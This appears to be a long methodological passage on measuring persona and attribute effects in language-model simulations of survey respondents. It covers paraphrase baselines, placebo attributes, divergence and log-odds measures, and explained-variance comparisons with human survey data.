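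The remedy is to list the reasonable configurations beforehand, run them all and publish every result. Cummins recommends a specification curve, a chart that arranges the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one below it. Readers can then see whether the sign of the difference ever changes, and whether one choice is responsible. Four choices with three options each make 81 configurations. Comparing two personas, with ten runs per persona in each configuration, takes 1,620 calls, which is affordable for most survey questions.

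The list should include only configurations that ask the same question. If it mixed prompts to answer as a 71-year-old woman with prompts to predict how such women answer, the results would look less stable than they are. Rewordings that keep the meaning belong on the list, and the changes they produce can also be compared with the effect of an attribute. Configurations that produce many refusals or unreadable answers should stay in the report, with the number of failures, because the choice to leave them out can also affect the conclusion.

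If 78 of 81 configurations show the older persona less worried about climate change, the result doesn't depend on happening to choose a particular prompt. It may still be wrong about people, since all 81 could share an error from the model's training and so aren't independent pieces of evidence. The average of the configurations isn't a safe estimate either. In Cummins's first study it was 0.21, close to the human figure of 0.26, but a different list of models and prompts would have had a different average.

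Someone who needs a single configuration can choose it with one part of the human data and test it on the rest. Cummins tried this in both studies. In the second, with 500 people, the best configuration's correlation with the human associations was 0.88 in the half used to choose it and 0.80 in the other. In the first, with 85 people, the chosen configuration produced a correlation that differed from the human one by 0.003 in one half and 0.38 in the other. A few dozen respondents are too few to select a configuration, and a researcher who has several hundred should consider whether their responses already answer the question without a simulation.

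## Comparing an attribute change with a harmless rewording

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical cases, each with four possible answers, after removing cases in which the patient's gender was medically relevant. The model changed its answer in 14.9 percent of cases when they changed the gender, replacing "he" with "she" and "male" with "female", and in 14.1 percent when they kept the gender and reworded one sentence. The 0.8-point gap could easily be chance, although the 14.9 percent alone would look like bias.

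A changed answer doesn't show that the attribute mattered, because changing a fact in a prompt also changes its wording, and models react to wording even when the meaning stays the same. Beck and colleagues saw this when they reworded instructions, and *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) cites work in which format changes alone moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

On a larger version of the model, with 70 billion parameters, the gender swap changed 7.4 percent of answers and the rewording changed 6.0 percent. The difference is small but statistically significant, so gender had some effect on this model. Still, most of the answers that changed with the gender swap would probably have changed with any edit of the same size.

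### Making a fair comparison

Yang and colleagues use the effect of a rewording as a yardstick, or paraphrase baseline. Their test has four steps.

1. Make the attribute edit. Change the attribute wherever it appears and leave everything else alone. Then count the insertions, deletions and replacements of tokens needed to turn the old prompt into the new one, and divide by the length of the old prompt.

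2. Make a paraphrase of the original prompt that keeps the meaning and changes the same share of tokens. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write these. A program told it how far it was from the target, and it had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point.

3. Run the model on the original, the edited prompt and the paraphrase with the same settings. Measure how far the answer moves from the original under each change.

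4. For every question, subtract the paraphrase's change from the attribute's change, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

If Δᵢ is that difference on question *i*, *s* its standard deviation and *N* the number of questions, the test statistic is

*t* = Δ̄ / (*s*/√*N*).

Suppose 100 questions give an average difference of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.08. Then *t* is 2.5, and chance alone would produce a value that high less than 1 percent of the time. Subtracting within each question helps because some questions are so finely balanced that almost any edit changes the answer, and they would otherwise add noise to both averages.

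The paraphrase must change as much of the text as the attribute edit does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5 to 60 percent, the share of changed answers from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6 to 14 percent on one medical question and from 5 to 13 percent on another. A heavy rewording could therefore make a one-word attribute edit look harmless, and a light one could make a long edit look important. They also used a simpler baseline, an irrelevant sentence placed before the case ("A family member came with me to the appointment."), but its length does not vary with the size of the edit.

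### Three measures of change

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen answer differs between two versions of a prompt. It is easy to understand and works with any model, but it misses every change that doesn't alter the chosen answer.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the full distributions of answers. If *P* and *Q* are the distributions before and after the edit, and *M* is the average of the two, then

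JSD = ½ Σₖ *P*(*k*) log₂[*P*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)] + ½ Σₖ *Q*(*k*) log₂[*Q*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)],

where *k* runs over the possible answers. It is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no answer in common. For example, suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95 to 85 percent. *M* gives "yes" 90 percent. The two sums are 0.024 and 0.018, and their average is 0.021 bits. The model still prefers "yes", so the flip rate records nothing.

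| Probability of "yes" | Does the answer flip? | Divergence (bits) | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 85% to 95% | No | 0.021 | +1.21 |
| 55% to 45% | Yes | 0.007 | −0.40 |

The last row shows a flip with a third of the divergence. Yang and colleagues also ran simulations with a known effect size. In these, the divergence often detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed.

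The divergence ignores direction, as the first two rows show. The log-odds of a probability *p* are log[*p*/(1−*p*)], and a shift in them has a sign. To estimate a systematic shift, Yang and colleagues fit the regression

Δᵢ = β*d*ᵢ + εᵢ.

In the study of biographies, *d*ᵢ is +1 if the edit changes a man to a woman and −1 if it changes a woman to a man. Δᵢ is the log-odds of an answer after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase, and εᵢ is the part of Δᵢ that gender doesn't explain. The estimate of β is the average of *d*ᵢΔᵢ, so shifts in random directions cancel out and a consistent bias remains. If changing a man to a woman lowers the log-odds of "professor" by 0.8 and the reverse edit raises them by 0.2, the estimate is the average of −0.8 and −0.2, which is −0.5.

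### What survived the comparison

MedPerturb is a set of medical cases that Gourabathina and colleagues built to test how models respond to changes in the way a case is written. They concluded that changes of gender and style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues reanalysed 100 of the cases with two Llama 3.1 models. The models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as lab tests. The four edits to the cases swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain language, or added colourful language such as exclamations.

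With five measures of change, this made 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline, and only five were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five concerned colourful language on the smaller model. They reflect two effects, one on managing at home and one on visiting a clinic, that appeared on several measures. Neither gender edit was significant on any question, even when compared with the irrelevant sentence.

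Rerunning the same prompts would not have been enough to reach this result. Yang and colleagues also drew ten answers per prompt and checked which edits changed the answers by more than sampling error. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 passed that check, but 12 of those 14 failed when the edits were compared with paraphrases. The paraphrase test was more demanding and used different measures, so the change of baseline may not explain all 12 failures.

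A test that rejects nearly everything might be too strict. To check this, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87 percent of cases on the smaller model and 96 percent on the larger, far more than with paraphrases. They then asked the same question after making the patient one year older, which shouldn't change the answer. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was barely significant (*p* = 0.046). On the larger model, the edit had little effect. These controls show that the test detects a very large effect and mostly doesn't react to an irrelevant edit, but not how it performs on the modest effects that most researchers look for.

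The choice of baseline can decide the result. Yang and colleagues used Q-Pain, another set of medical cases, to test for racial bias in decisions about pain treatment. With an irrelevant sentence as the baseline, describing a patient as Asian instead of white made the old model GPT-2 Large significantly more likely to refuse treatment. The effect practically disappeared when the baseline was a matched paraphrase.

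### Equal sizes, different directions

DiscrimEval is a benchmark by Tamkin and colleagues in which a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people with stated ages, races and genders. Yang and colleagues used 70 of its scenarios and made 14 changes to a reference profile, a 60-year-old white man. None of the changes had a significantly different effect from a matched paraphrase on any measure, in either of the two Llama models, although the raw effects were large. With Llama-3.1-70B, changing the race from white to Black raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, and changing the age to 100 lowered them by 0.72.

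All five measures in this analysis compare how much the answers change, not whether they change in a consistent direction, so they don't show that the demographic effects were just noise from the wording. Suppose that an attribute raises the log-odds by 1 in all 70 scenarios, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half of the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half. The changes are equally large, so a comparison of sizes finds little or no difference. But the attribute favours the same group every time, so its effect would remain over thousands of decisions, while the effects of paraphrasing would average out.

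Yang and colleagues didn't apply the signed regression to DiscrimEval, because every change goes from the reference profile to another one and none goes the other way. A simpler test could still compare the average log-odds after the attribute edit with the average after the paraphrase. Without such a test, the published result shows only that the effects of demographic changes weren't detectably larger than those of rewordings, not that they were equally random.

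Measuring the direction of changes can reveal an effect that the flip rate barely shows. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, far more than chance would explain. But it flipped the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the model was usually so confident that a shift of 0.5 didn't change its answer. If the model had been undecided, the same shift would have lowered the probability of "professor" from 50 to 38 percent.

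Which measure matters depends on how many wordings of a prompt are used. Someone who draws a conclusion from one wording needs to know whether the attribute's effect is larger than the wording's, because the wording could have produced the whole result. Averaging over many wordings makes it possible to study attribute effects much smaller than the effect of wording, provided the attribute effects have a consistent direction.

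### What a null result leaves open

A paraphrase may change the meaning. One MedPerturb case is a message from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes ache when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token out of 58, so the matched paraphrase also changes one, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one. The new wording arguably describes a slightly worse ache, and a doctor might care more about that than about the patient's gender. If paraphrases change the meaning like this, the baseline is too high and can hide a real effect of the attribute.

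Small samples can also hide a real effect. In the 919-case MedQA experiment, the reported *p*-value implies that the gap of 0.8 points was uncertain by roughly 2.6 points either way, so gender could still have changed about 3 percent more of the answers than paraphrasing did. MedPerturb had only 100 cases and DiscrimEval only 70 scenarios, so larger effects could have gone unnoticed there.

Comparing sizes also makes an attribute's effect look smaller than it is. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the attribute and the wording shift the log-odds independently. If their typical shifts are σₐ and σ_w, the typical combined shift is √(σₐ² + σ_w²). An attribute with half the effect of a rewording therefore makes the combined shift only 12 percent larger than the rewording's alone, so failing to distinguish the result from a paraphrase's doesn't show that the attribute has no effect.

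Matching also works poorly for large edits. Colourful or uncertain language often changed more than half of the tokens, and in 153 of the 196 MedPerturb cases with a target above 20 percent, the paraphrase fell short of the target, by 27 percentage points on average. Because these paraphrases were too mild, the null results for uncertain language are more convincing, but the positive result for colourful language is slightly less so. Nearly all the paraphrases for the gender edits were close to their targets.

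The divergence also requires token probabilities, which Yang and colleagues note are unavailable for models such as Anthropic's Claude. These can be estimated from the answers in repeated runs, but random variation between runs then increases the measured divergence. When a model regularly chooses among five options, two batches of 100 runs from the same prompt diverge by about 0.014 bits on average. If the attribute edit and the paraphrase are tested with the same number of runs, this increase is roughly equal for both and mostly cancels out in the paired difference.

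Passing or failing the test also doesn't settle whether a model is fair. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of how susceptible different groups are to misinformation, cautions that a flip doesn't prove stereotyping, and that a model with few flips may still treat groups differently through the beliefs it associates with them.

### Testing a played persona

The patients, the people in the biographies and the people in DiscrimEval are all third parties whom the model judges, so the results can't be carried over to a persona that the model plays. The same method can still be used to test such a persona.

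The two invented prompts about climate change differ in wording as well as age, although the introduction presented them as differing only in age. The wording could therefore account for part of the 0.62 gap in average worry. Combining each age with each wording separates the effect of age from the effect of wording. In the table, the original prompts are at the top left and bottom right, and the other two figures are also invented.

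| Wording | Age 24 | Age 71 |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a woman of … and live in a small town" | 3.96 | 3.52 |
| "You are a …-year-old woman who lives in a small town" | 3.80 | 3.34 |

Raising the stated age from 24 to 71 lowers the average by 0.44 in one wording and 0.46 in the other. Changing the wording lowers it by 0.16 at age 24 and 0.18 at age 71. With 100 runs per prompt, the average effects, 0.45 for age and 0.17 for wording, are each uncertain by about 0.14. Age has the larger effect, but the wording produced more than a quarter of the original gap.

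This rewording changes much more text than changing the age does, so it isn't a matched baseline. Replacing "24" with "71" changes one word, so a matched paraphrase would also change one, for instance by turning "a small town" into "a little town". Any single paraphrase may have an unusually small or large effect, so it is better to write several and average their effects.

One question about climate change isn't enough either. Before seeing any answers, the researcher could choose 100 survey questions on which age plausibly matters. A good persona wouldn't change its answers to questions on which age shouldn't matter, so including them would dilute the average. For each question, she would record the distribution of answers for the original persona, the older persona and the paraphrases, and calculate the divergences. For the two original prompts about the climate, the divergence is about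 0.12 bits, and the most common answer changes from "very worried" to "somewhat worried". If the paraphrases moved the answers by 0.03 bits on average, the difference for this question would be 0.09 bits. She would then run the *t*-test on all 100 differences.

To test direction, she also has to predict in advance which way each answer will move. On the climate question, she might predict that the older persona will worry less. She can then code every shift in the predicted direction as positive and every other shift as negative, and test whether the average shift is higher than with the paraphrases.

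Rewording can also change how strongly an attribute affects the answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured this for personas played by open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short persona statement, a situation and a choice between two answers. Zhou and colleagues changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as the persona's tolerance of risk, and recorded the shift in the log-odds between the two answers. They then tested whether effects measured with one wording predicted the effects on new questions with another. In all six trained models, effects re-estimated with the new wording gave better predictions than those measured with the old one.

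Some of these rewordings changed the perspective from which the model answered, which is a bigger change than replacing "small" with "little". Still, an attribute whose effect exceeds the paraphrase baseline in one wording may have a weaker effect in another, so it is worth testing the attribute edit in several wordings, as in the table, as well as paraphrasing the original prompt.

### Placebo attributes

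A paraphrase doesn't change the persona's facts, so it can't show what happens when a prompt adds a fact of any kind, relevant or not. To test that, the researcher needs a placebo attribute, such as a house number, which shouldn't affect the answer.

Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, took the idea for this comparison from drug trials. A patient may improve after taking any pill, so doctors compare the drug with a pill that has no active ingredient. In earlier studies of cultural bias, researchers told models that a person came from Japan or Morocco and attributed the changed answers to culture, without checking whether another detail would have changed them as much.

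Mukherjee and colleagues described people by one detail at a time. The cultural cues were country, name, food and words for relatives. The placebos were a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Each type of cue had 30 values, and each value appeared in five wordings. Four models answered 50 questions from each of four collections. Two collections covered subjects that depend on culture, such as etiquette, and two covered subjects that supposedly don't, such as science. For each question, they counted how often each value of the cue led to each answer, and calculated how much the counts varied between values.

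If a model used culture sensibly, its answers would vary most when the prompt gave a cultural cue and the question was about culture. Only GPT-4 came close to this. Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 varied about as much with the placebos as with the cultural cues. On 50 science questions, Llama changed 7 answers when the prompt mentioned India and 14 when it mentioned biryani. One of the moral questions concerned someone who picks a neighbour's prized roses. When the prompt described someone learning the programming language Groovy, Llama called the statement acceptable because it was grammatical, but when the language was Java, it treated the question as a moral one and called the act unacceptable.

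One weakness of the study is that its placebos may not be inert, since a disease or a hobby could reasonably affect some answers. Each value also had only one answer per wording, so random variation between runs counted as an effect of the cue. The models are also old. In the published version of the paper, Mukherjee and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly, casting doubt on the method only for models that aren't stable enough when arbitrary details change.

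*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) tested role-play prompts with both demographic and placebo attributes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how offensive or polite texts were on a five-point scale. Some prompts gave the persona the gender, race, age, occupation and education of a real person who had rated the same text. The placebo prompts gave it a random height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and thing it enjoyed. The table shows the average distance, in points, between the model's ratings with these personas and its ratings without personal details. The placebo averages come from the published breakdown by attribute.

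| Task and model | Demographic attributes | Placebo attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Offensiveness, Claude | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Politeness, GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Politeness, Claude | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The placebos shifted the ratings about as much as the demographics did, and shifted offensiveness ratings more. Schäfer and colleagues still conclude that demographic prompting has a more systematic effect, because the size of the shift depended on the demographic value but hardly on the placebo value. In their best example, Claude's politeness ratings, the shift grew from 0.16 for personas aged 18 to 24 to 0.26 for those over 65, but stayed between 0.16 and 0.21 for all 44 placebo values.

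Other examples are weaker. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings shifted by 0.29 for non-binary personas, compared with 0.18 for men and 0.20 for women. But they also shifted by 0.29 for personas born under Cancer, and non-binary personas gave only 124 ratings. Schäfer and colleagues ran each experiment once, so an unknown part of every shift is random variation between runs. They also measured absolute distances, which don't show whether the older personas rated the texts as more or less polite.

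Averaging results over personas can make a real effect look no larger than a placebo's. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated financial agents, used as its placebo a neutral notice in the prompt saying that the simulation was for research. The notice made Claude Sonnet 4.6 follow its persona very slightly less well. A memory text in another condition had effects about ten times as large, but in opposite directions for different personas. These effects cancelled out when averaged over all personas, and the difference between the memory text and the placebo wasn't significant. Researchers should therefore compare the attribute with the placebo separately for each persona before averaging.

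*Principled Personas* (2025) reports that irrelevant details, such as names and colours, can also make a model worse at tasks with correct answers, so a placebo shift may be harmful even if it is random.

The best placebo depends on the comparison. If the study adds an age to a prompt that had none, the placebo should add an irrelevant fact of about the same length in the same place. If the study changes the age from 24 to 71, a house number works well because "You are a woman who lives at number 24 in a small town" can become "number 71" with the same change of digits. If the answers shift as much as they did for age, that would suggest the model was reacting to the numbers.

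Few facts about a person reveal nothing else about them. A height of 140 cm may suggest a child, a favourite programming language suggests a certain education, and some models may associate pink with women. The researcher can ask the model to guess the persona's age, sex and job with each placebo value, and drop the values that change the guesses. Using several placebos is safer than using one, because a single placebo might have an unusually small effect or carry a hint that nobody noticed.

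## Measuring how much of the answer the attributes decide

An attribute that passes the paraphrase test changes a persona's answers more than a rewording does, but its effect may still be much larger or much smaller than it is among real people. A researcher can check this by measuring how much of the variation in answers the attributes account for, both among the personas and among the people they describe.

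### Explained variance on the human scale

Suchecki and Florès start from *R*², the share of the variance in a set of answers that a regression can predict from the attributes. They then multiply it by the variance of the model's answers relative to that of people's answers:

*E* = *R*² × Var(model's answers) / Var(people's answers).

For real people the second factor is 1, so *E* equals *R*². For a model it can be close to zero, because the model may give nearly every persona the same answer. Suppose 990 of 1,000 personas are "very worried" about climate change and the other ten, the only farmers, are "somewhat worried". Occupation predicts every answer, so *R*² is 1, but the answers hardly vary, which makes *E* close to zero.

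In the invented example of the women aged 24 and 71, the averages of 3.96 and 3.34 each lie 0.31 from their midpoint, so age accounts for a variance of 0.31², or 0.096. The total variance over the 200 runs is 0.64, which makes *R*² 0.15. Suppose real women's answers have a variance of 1 and the average answers at the two ages differ by only 0.2. Then *E* is 0.096 for the model and 0.01 for the women, so age explains almost ten times as much variance in the personas' answers as in the real women's.

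### Fourteen thousand people and their personas

Suchecki and Florès based their personas on 14,000 respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. For each of the 15 questions, they fitted a regression to four fifths of the sample and predicted the answers of the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth held out until every answer had a prediction. They did this separately for the respondents, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, using the same 31 attributes as predictors each time. The table shows averages over the 15 questions.

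| | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R*² | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Variance relative to people | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| *E* | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Unexplained variance, human scale | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

On the human scale, the attributes explain 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call it over-determination when attributes decide a model's answers far more strongly than real people's. The other averages in a column don't multiply to exactly *E* (0.731 × 0.615 is 0.450, not 0.468) because *E* is the average of 15 products, one for each question.

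The high *R*² is not very surprising, because the model has only the prompt to go on, whereas a person's answer depends on a whole life, of which 31 attributes record little. Gemini also ran at a temperature of zero, so a flexible enough regression could predict nearly all of its answers. *E* is more informative, because nothing forces it above the human figure. A model that gave each persona the average answer of real people with the same attributes would have an *R*² of about 1 but an *E* of 0.192.

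Suchecki and Florès argue that the models answer close to that average, which they call the expected answer. Some evidence supports this. Gemini's answers correlate with the estimated expected answers at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, compared with 0.44 for people's own answers. The models' answers correlate at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular people behind the personas. But the models' high *E* means that their answers differ between profiles much more than the expected answers do. Roughly 0.32 of Gemini's 0.617 and 0.20 of GPT-5-mini's 0.468 follow the human pattern, calculated from the published figures for each question. The rest is variation that goes with the attributes in the models' answers but not in people's, so the models do more than remove the individual noise from human answers.

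Noise in people's answers may lower the human *R*², since someone asked again a week later might answer differently. If 30 percent of the variation in human answers were noise, correcting for it would raise the human *R*² from 0.192 to 0.274, still far below GPT-5-mini's 0.88 after a similar correction. The ratios on the human scale, 3.2 and 2.4, would stay the same, because random noise adds to the total variance of people's answers but not to the part the attributes explain.

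Noise in the attributes is a more serious problem, and Suchecki and Florès don't correct for it. Each of the 21 values comes from a single survey item, and a respondent who chose "like me" might choose "somewhat like me" a month later. This noise weakens the link between values and opinions in the human data but not in the model's answers, which are based on the recorded values. As a rough guide, if half of the variation in the recorded values were noise, the values' contribution to the human *E* would double from 0.07 to 0.14. Their contribution is 0.31 for Gemini and 0.35 for GPT-5-mini, so noise could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

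### Where the models overreact and where they don't

The averages hide large differences between questions. The table gives *E* for six of the 15.

| Question | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should children learn obedience above all? | 0.228 | 1.220 | 1.217 |
| Can most people be trusted? | 0.172 | 1.213 | 0.544 |
| How satisfied are you with life? | 0.224 | 0.826 | 0.411 |
| How worried are you about climate change? | 0.167 | 0.290 | 0.362 |
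| Does the political system let people like you have a say? | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.192 |
| How interested are you in politics? | 0.208 | 0.100 | 0.054 |

A value above 1 means that the attributes alone produce more variation in the model's answers than people's answers have in total. On obedience, simulated respondents vary more than people do, and nearly all of the excess is associated with the attributes, so simulated respondents do not always vary too little.

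Interest in politics is the clear exception. "Quite interested" makes up 80 percent of Gemini's answers and 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's, but only 33 percent of people's. One person in five is not at all interested, but the models gave that answer for only about one persona in a thousand. The models' answers vary little, though the attributes still predict much of that variation (*R*² is 0.44 and 0.41). The models therefore hardly distinguish the politically engaged from the indifferent, even though *R*² alone would suggest the usual strong effect of attributes.

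### The attribute closest in meaning to the question

To find out which attributes affect the answers most, Suchecki and Florès added them to the regression one at a time, in many random orders, and averaged how much each one improved the fit. This method, called a Shapley decomposition, divides the explained variance among attributes even when they overlap, as health and age do. The table shows how much a closely related value contributes to the answers to four questions, first as a share of the explained variance and then in units of *E*.

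| Question and value | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate worry: caring for nature | 48% (0.079) | 48% (0.138) | 70% (0.253) |
| Reducing income differences: equal treatment | 14% (0.013) | 48% (0.175) | 67% (0.230) |
| Obedience in children: following rules | 10% (0.024) | 39% (0.477) | 67% (0.818) |
| Religiosity: following traditions | 41% (0.108) | 20% (0.141) | 31% (0.185) |

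People who follow rules are only slightly more likely than others to want obedient children, but GPT-5-mini treats following rules almost as an answer to the question about obedience. Suchecki and Florès call this semantic anchoring. It doesn't appear in every comparison of shares, since caring for nature has the same share on climate worry for Gemini as for people, and the closest value on religiosity has a larger share for people than for either model. But in units of *E*, the closest value contributes more for the models than for people in all four rows.

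Country shows the opposite pattern, accounting for 32 percent of the explained variance for people, 14 percent for Gemini and 9 percent for GPT-5-mini. Knowing that somebody lives in Poland rather than Sweden helps a statistician a lot in predicting their trust in others, but the word "Poland" has no obvious connection with the word "trust". The models differ from the human regression in which attributes explain the most variance, but they don't rely on fewer attributes. Their explained variance is spread as if seven or eight attributes contributed equally, compared with about six for people.

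Suchecki and Florès always put the values last in the prompt, directly before the question, so position could account for part of the values' overall weight. Position can't easily explain why caring for nature dominates one question and following rules another, since both were in the same place every time.

### Taking the strongest attributes away

A regression shows only that an attribute and an answer are correlated. To test whether GPT-5-mini's answers depended on the attributes, Suchecki and Florès picked the top three for each question and withheld them from 1,000 of the personas. For climate worry, these were caring for nature, understanding different people, and equal treatment. One version of the prompt left out the three lines. Another kept them but gave each value as "not recorded", in case shortening the prompt itself changed the answers. They compared both with a third version,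 run in the same period, that included the full persona.

The average *E* fell from 0.427 with the full persona to 0.230 when the lines for these attributes were removed, and to 0.219 when their values were given as "not recorded". The model therefore used the attributes, and the length of the prompt made little difference. Withholding them changed the answer in 53 to 54 percent of cases, while two runs of an identical prompt differed in about 30 percent. On life satisfaction, withholding household income, health and main activity removed about 90 percent of the explained variance.

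When the model had less to go on, the most common answer to a question rose from 45 to 55 percent of the total, on average, so the answers didn't become more varied. Suchecki and Florès consider this the most important result of the test, because nothing in the output indicates that information is missing.

The model also relied more on the remaining attributes. In the answers to the full prompt, the 28 attributes outside the top three explained 0.184. Removing the lines for the top three raised this to 0.230, an increase that makes up for about a fifth of what was lost. This is good evidence that the model substitutes one attribute for another. An earlier test provides much weaker evidence. In that test, the second-ranked attribute became the strongest on 13 of 15 questions once the first was removed, but this would happen in most cases even if the model gave that attribute no extra weight.

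The experiment had no version that withheld three unimportant attributes, which would have shown how much removing any three lines changes the answers. The top three attributes make up about 60 percent of the explained variance for people too, so the loss of half the explained variance isn't by itself a sign of over-determination.

### More runs don't bring back the individual

Running each persona several times reproduces little of the variation among real people who share the same 31 attributes. Suchecki and Florès ran 1,000 personas through all 15 questions three times with GPT-5-mini, whose temperature was fixed at 1. Two answers to the same prompt were identical 70.5 percent of the time. The variance between runs was 0.098 on the human scale, which is 12 percent of the 0.808 that the attributes leave unexplained in people. That share ranged from under 5 percent for life satisfaction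 to 32 percent for loyalty towards leaders. A hundred runs of the 47-year-old Polish woman would give a fairly precise estimate of how the model plays her, but little idea of how much such women differ. The variation between runs is also of the wrong kind, since a persona that happens to be trusting in one run may not be in the next.

The models' answers to different questions are also more closely tied together. The measure for this, the participation ratio, can be written as

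*D* = 15² / Σⱼ Σₖ *r*ⱼₖ²,

where *r*ⱼₖ is the correlation between the answers to questions *j* and *k*, and the sum includes each question's correlation of 1 with itself. *D* is 15 if the answers to all the questions are uncorrelated, and 1 if they all rise and fall together. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. These figures correspond to a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 for people and 0.36 to 0.38 for the models. Each answer came from a separate call, so the models weren't trying to agree with what they had said before. If a few values influence many answers, those answers will move together.

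Noise in people's answers matters here, although Suchecki and Florès treat it as a separate issue. Random noise weakens correlations and so raises *D*. If 30 percent of the variation in every human answer were noise, removing it would lower the human figure to about 7.1. If nearly half were noise, removing it would eliminate the gap with Gemini. Comparing five dimensions with nearly ten therefore probably exaggerates the difference.

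These results come from two models, one survey and English prompts that cast the persona as a consumer. The repetition and masking tests used only GPT-5-mini. Florès founded FlashInsight, a company that offers synthetic samples, and Suchecki and Florès state that it had no role in the study. Most of the findings would do little to help such a company, though the conclusion that synthetic samples suit early market exploration is more favorable to it.

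### When the persona hardly matters

Other studies seem to show the reverse. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL:8B, a small open model that can read images, rate the mood of 50 city photographs from −2 (negative) to +2 (positive). They combined two genders, two income levels, two political orientations and three personalities into 24 personas, and ran each one 50 times per picture at a temperature of 0.1. On average, 87 percent of a persona's runs on a picture gave the same rating.

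The persona accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variation in the ratings. Ratings averaged −0.32 for low-income personas and −0.04 for high-income ones, the largest difference between any two values of an attribute. Average ratings differed by 0.10 between progressive and conservative personas, and did not differ between male and female ones. The model agreed with human raters at least as well without a persona as with one. With personas, it gave one of the two extreme ratings 78 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for people.

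The 0.8 percent isn't comparable with an *R*² of 0.7, because it pools all the pictures. Suppose the low-income persona rates a burnt-out car 1.0 and a park 4.6 on a five-point scale, while the high-income persona rates them 1.4 and 5.0. Income explains all of the variance in the ratings of either picture alone, but only about 1 percent of the variance in the four ratings together, because the pictures differ so much. Suchecki and Florès calculated *R*² for one question at a time, so differences between questions didn't affect their figures. Pooling can also hide disagreements between personas that run in opposite directions for different pictures. da Silva and colleagues don't report a figure for each picture, so readers can't tell how much of the variance in a single picture's ratings the persona explains.

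They also don't report how much income or gender affects real people's ratings of these photographs, so the lack of a gender effect in the model's ratings may be realistic.

### How little attributes explain when people label texts

There is good reason to expect small effects in tasks of this kind. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten collections of human judgements about texts, such as whether they were toxic, polite or ironic. The raters' attributes explained at most 10.6 percent of the variance, while differences between the texts explained up to about 70 percent. Pooling different texts is only part of the reason the attributes' share is small, because their figures imply that attributes explain only 1 to 15 percent of the variance left after removing differences between texts. By comparison, attributes that included political attitudes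 explained 72 percent of the variance in how Americans said they had voted in 2012.

Hu and Collier then tested whether models predict people's answers better when the attributes explain more of those answers. They combined each of 21 questions from the 2012 American National Election Studies with two sets of attributes. For each of the 42 combinations, they compared the real answers with predictions from a regression on the attributes and from a model playing the 600 respondents. The model generally predicted better where the regression did. One of the best models, a further-trained version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, captured about 81 percent of the variance that the regression explained. When the regression explained less than 10 percent of the variance, the model's predictions often explained none.

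This measures fidelity, not how much the persona changes the model's answers. Those answers can change a lot even when the attributes carry almost no information about how people answer. In one set of toxicity ratings, the raters' attributes explained 3 percent of the variance, yet adding them to the prompt raised the base Llama-2-70b's *R*² with the human ratings from 0.17 to 0.40. The attributes contain too little information to explain such a gain, so most of it probably came from some other effect of the longer prompt.

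### Does closeness explain the difference?

These results may differ because a persona changes the answer when one of its attributes is close in meaning to the question. Income, gender, politics and personality have little to do with a photograph of a street. Income is arguably the closest of the four, since it relates to whether a place looks poor, and it had the largest effect.

Differences between questions within one study are better evidence, because the model and the style of prompt stay the same. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two open models personas from the American part of the World Values Survey. Answers to most questions hardly changed, but answers to a few changed a great deal. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), GPT-4.1 received very detailed personas. Its answers accounted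 for 13.4 percent of the variation in how people departed from the average answer on ten questions about policy support, but only 0.4 percent on 29 questions outside that task. Closeness could produce both patterns, but neither study tests it directly, and the second measures how well the model's answers match people's.

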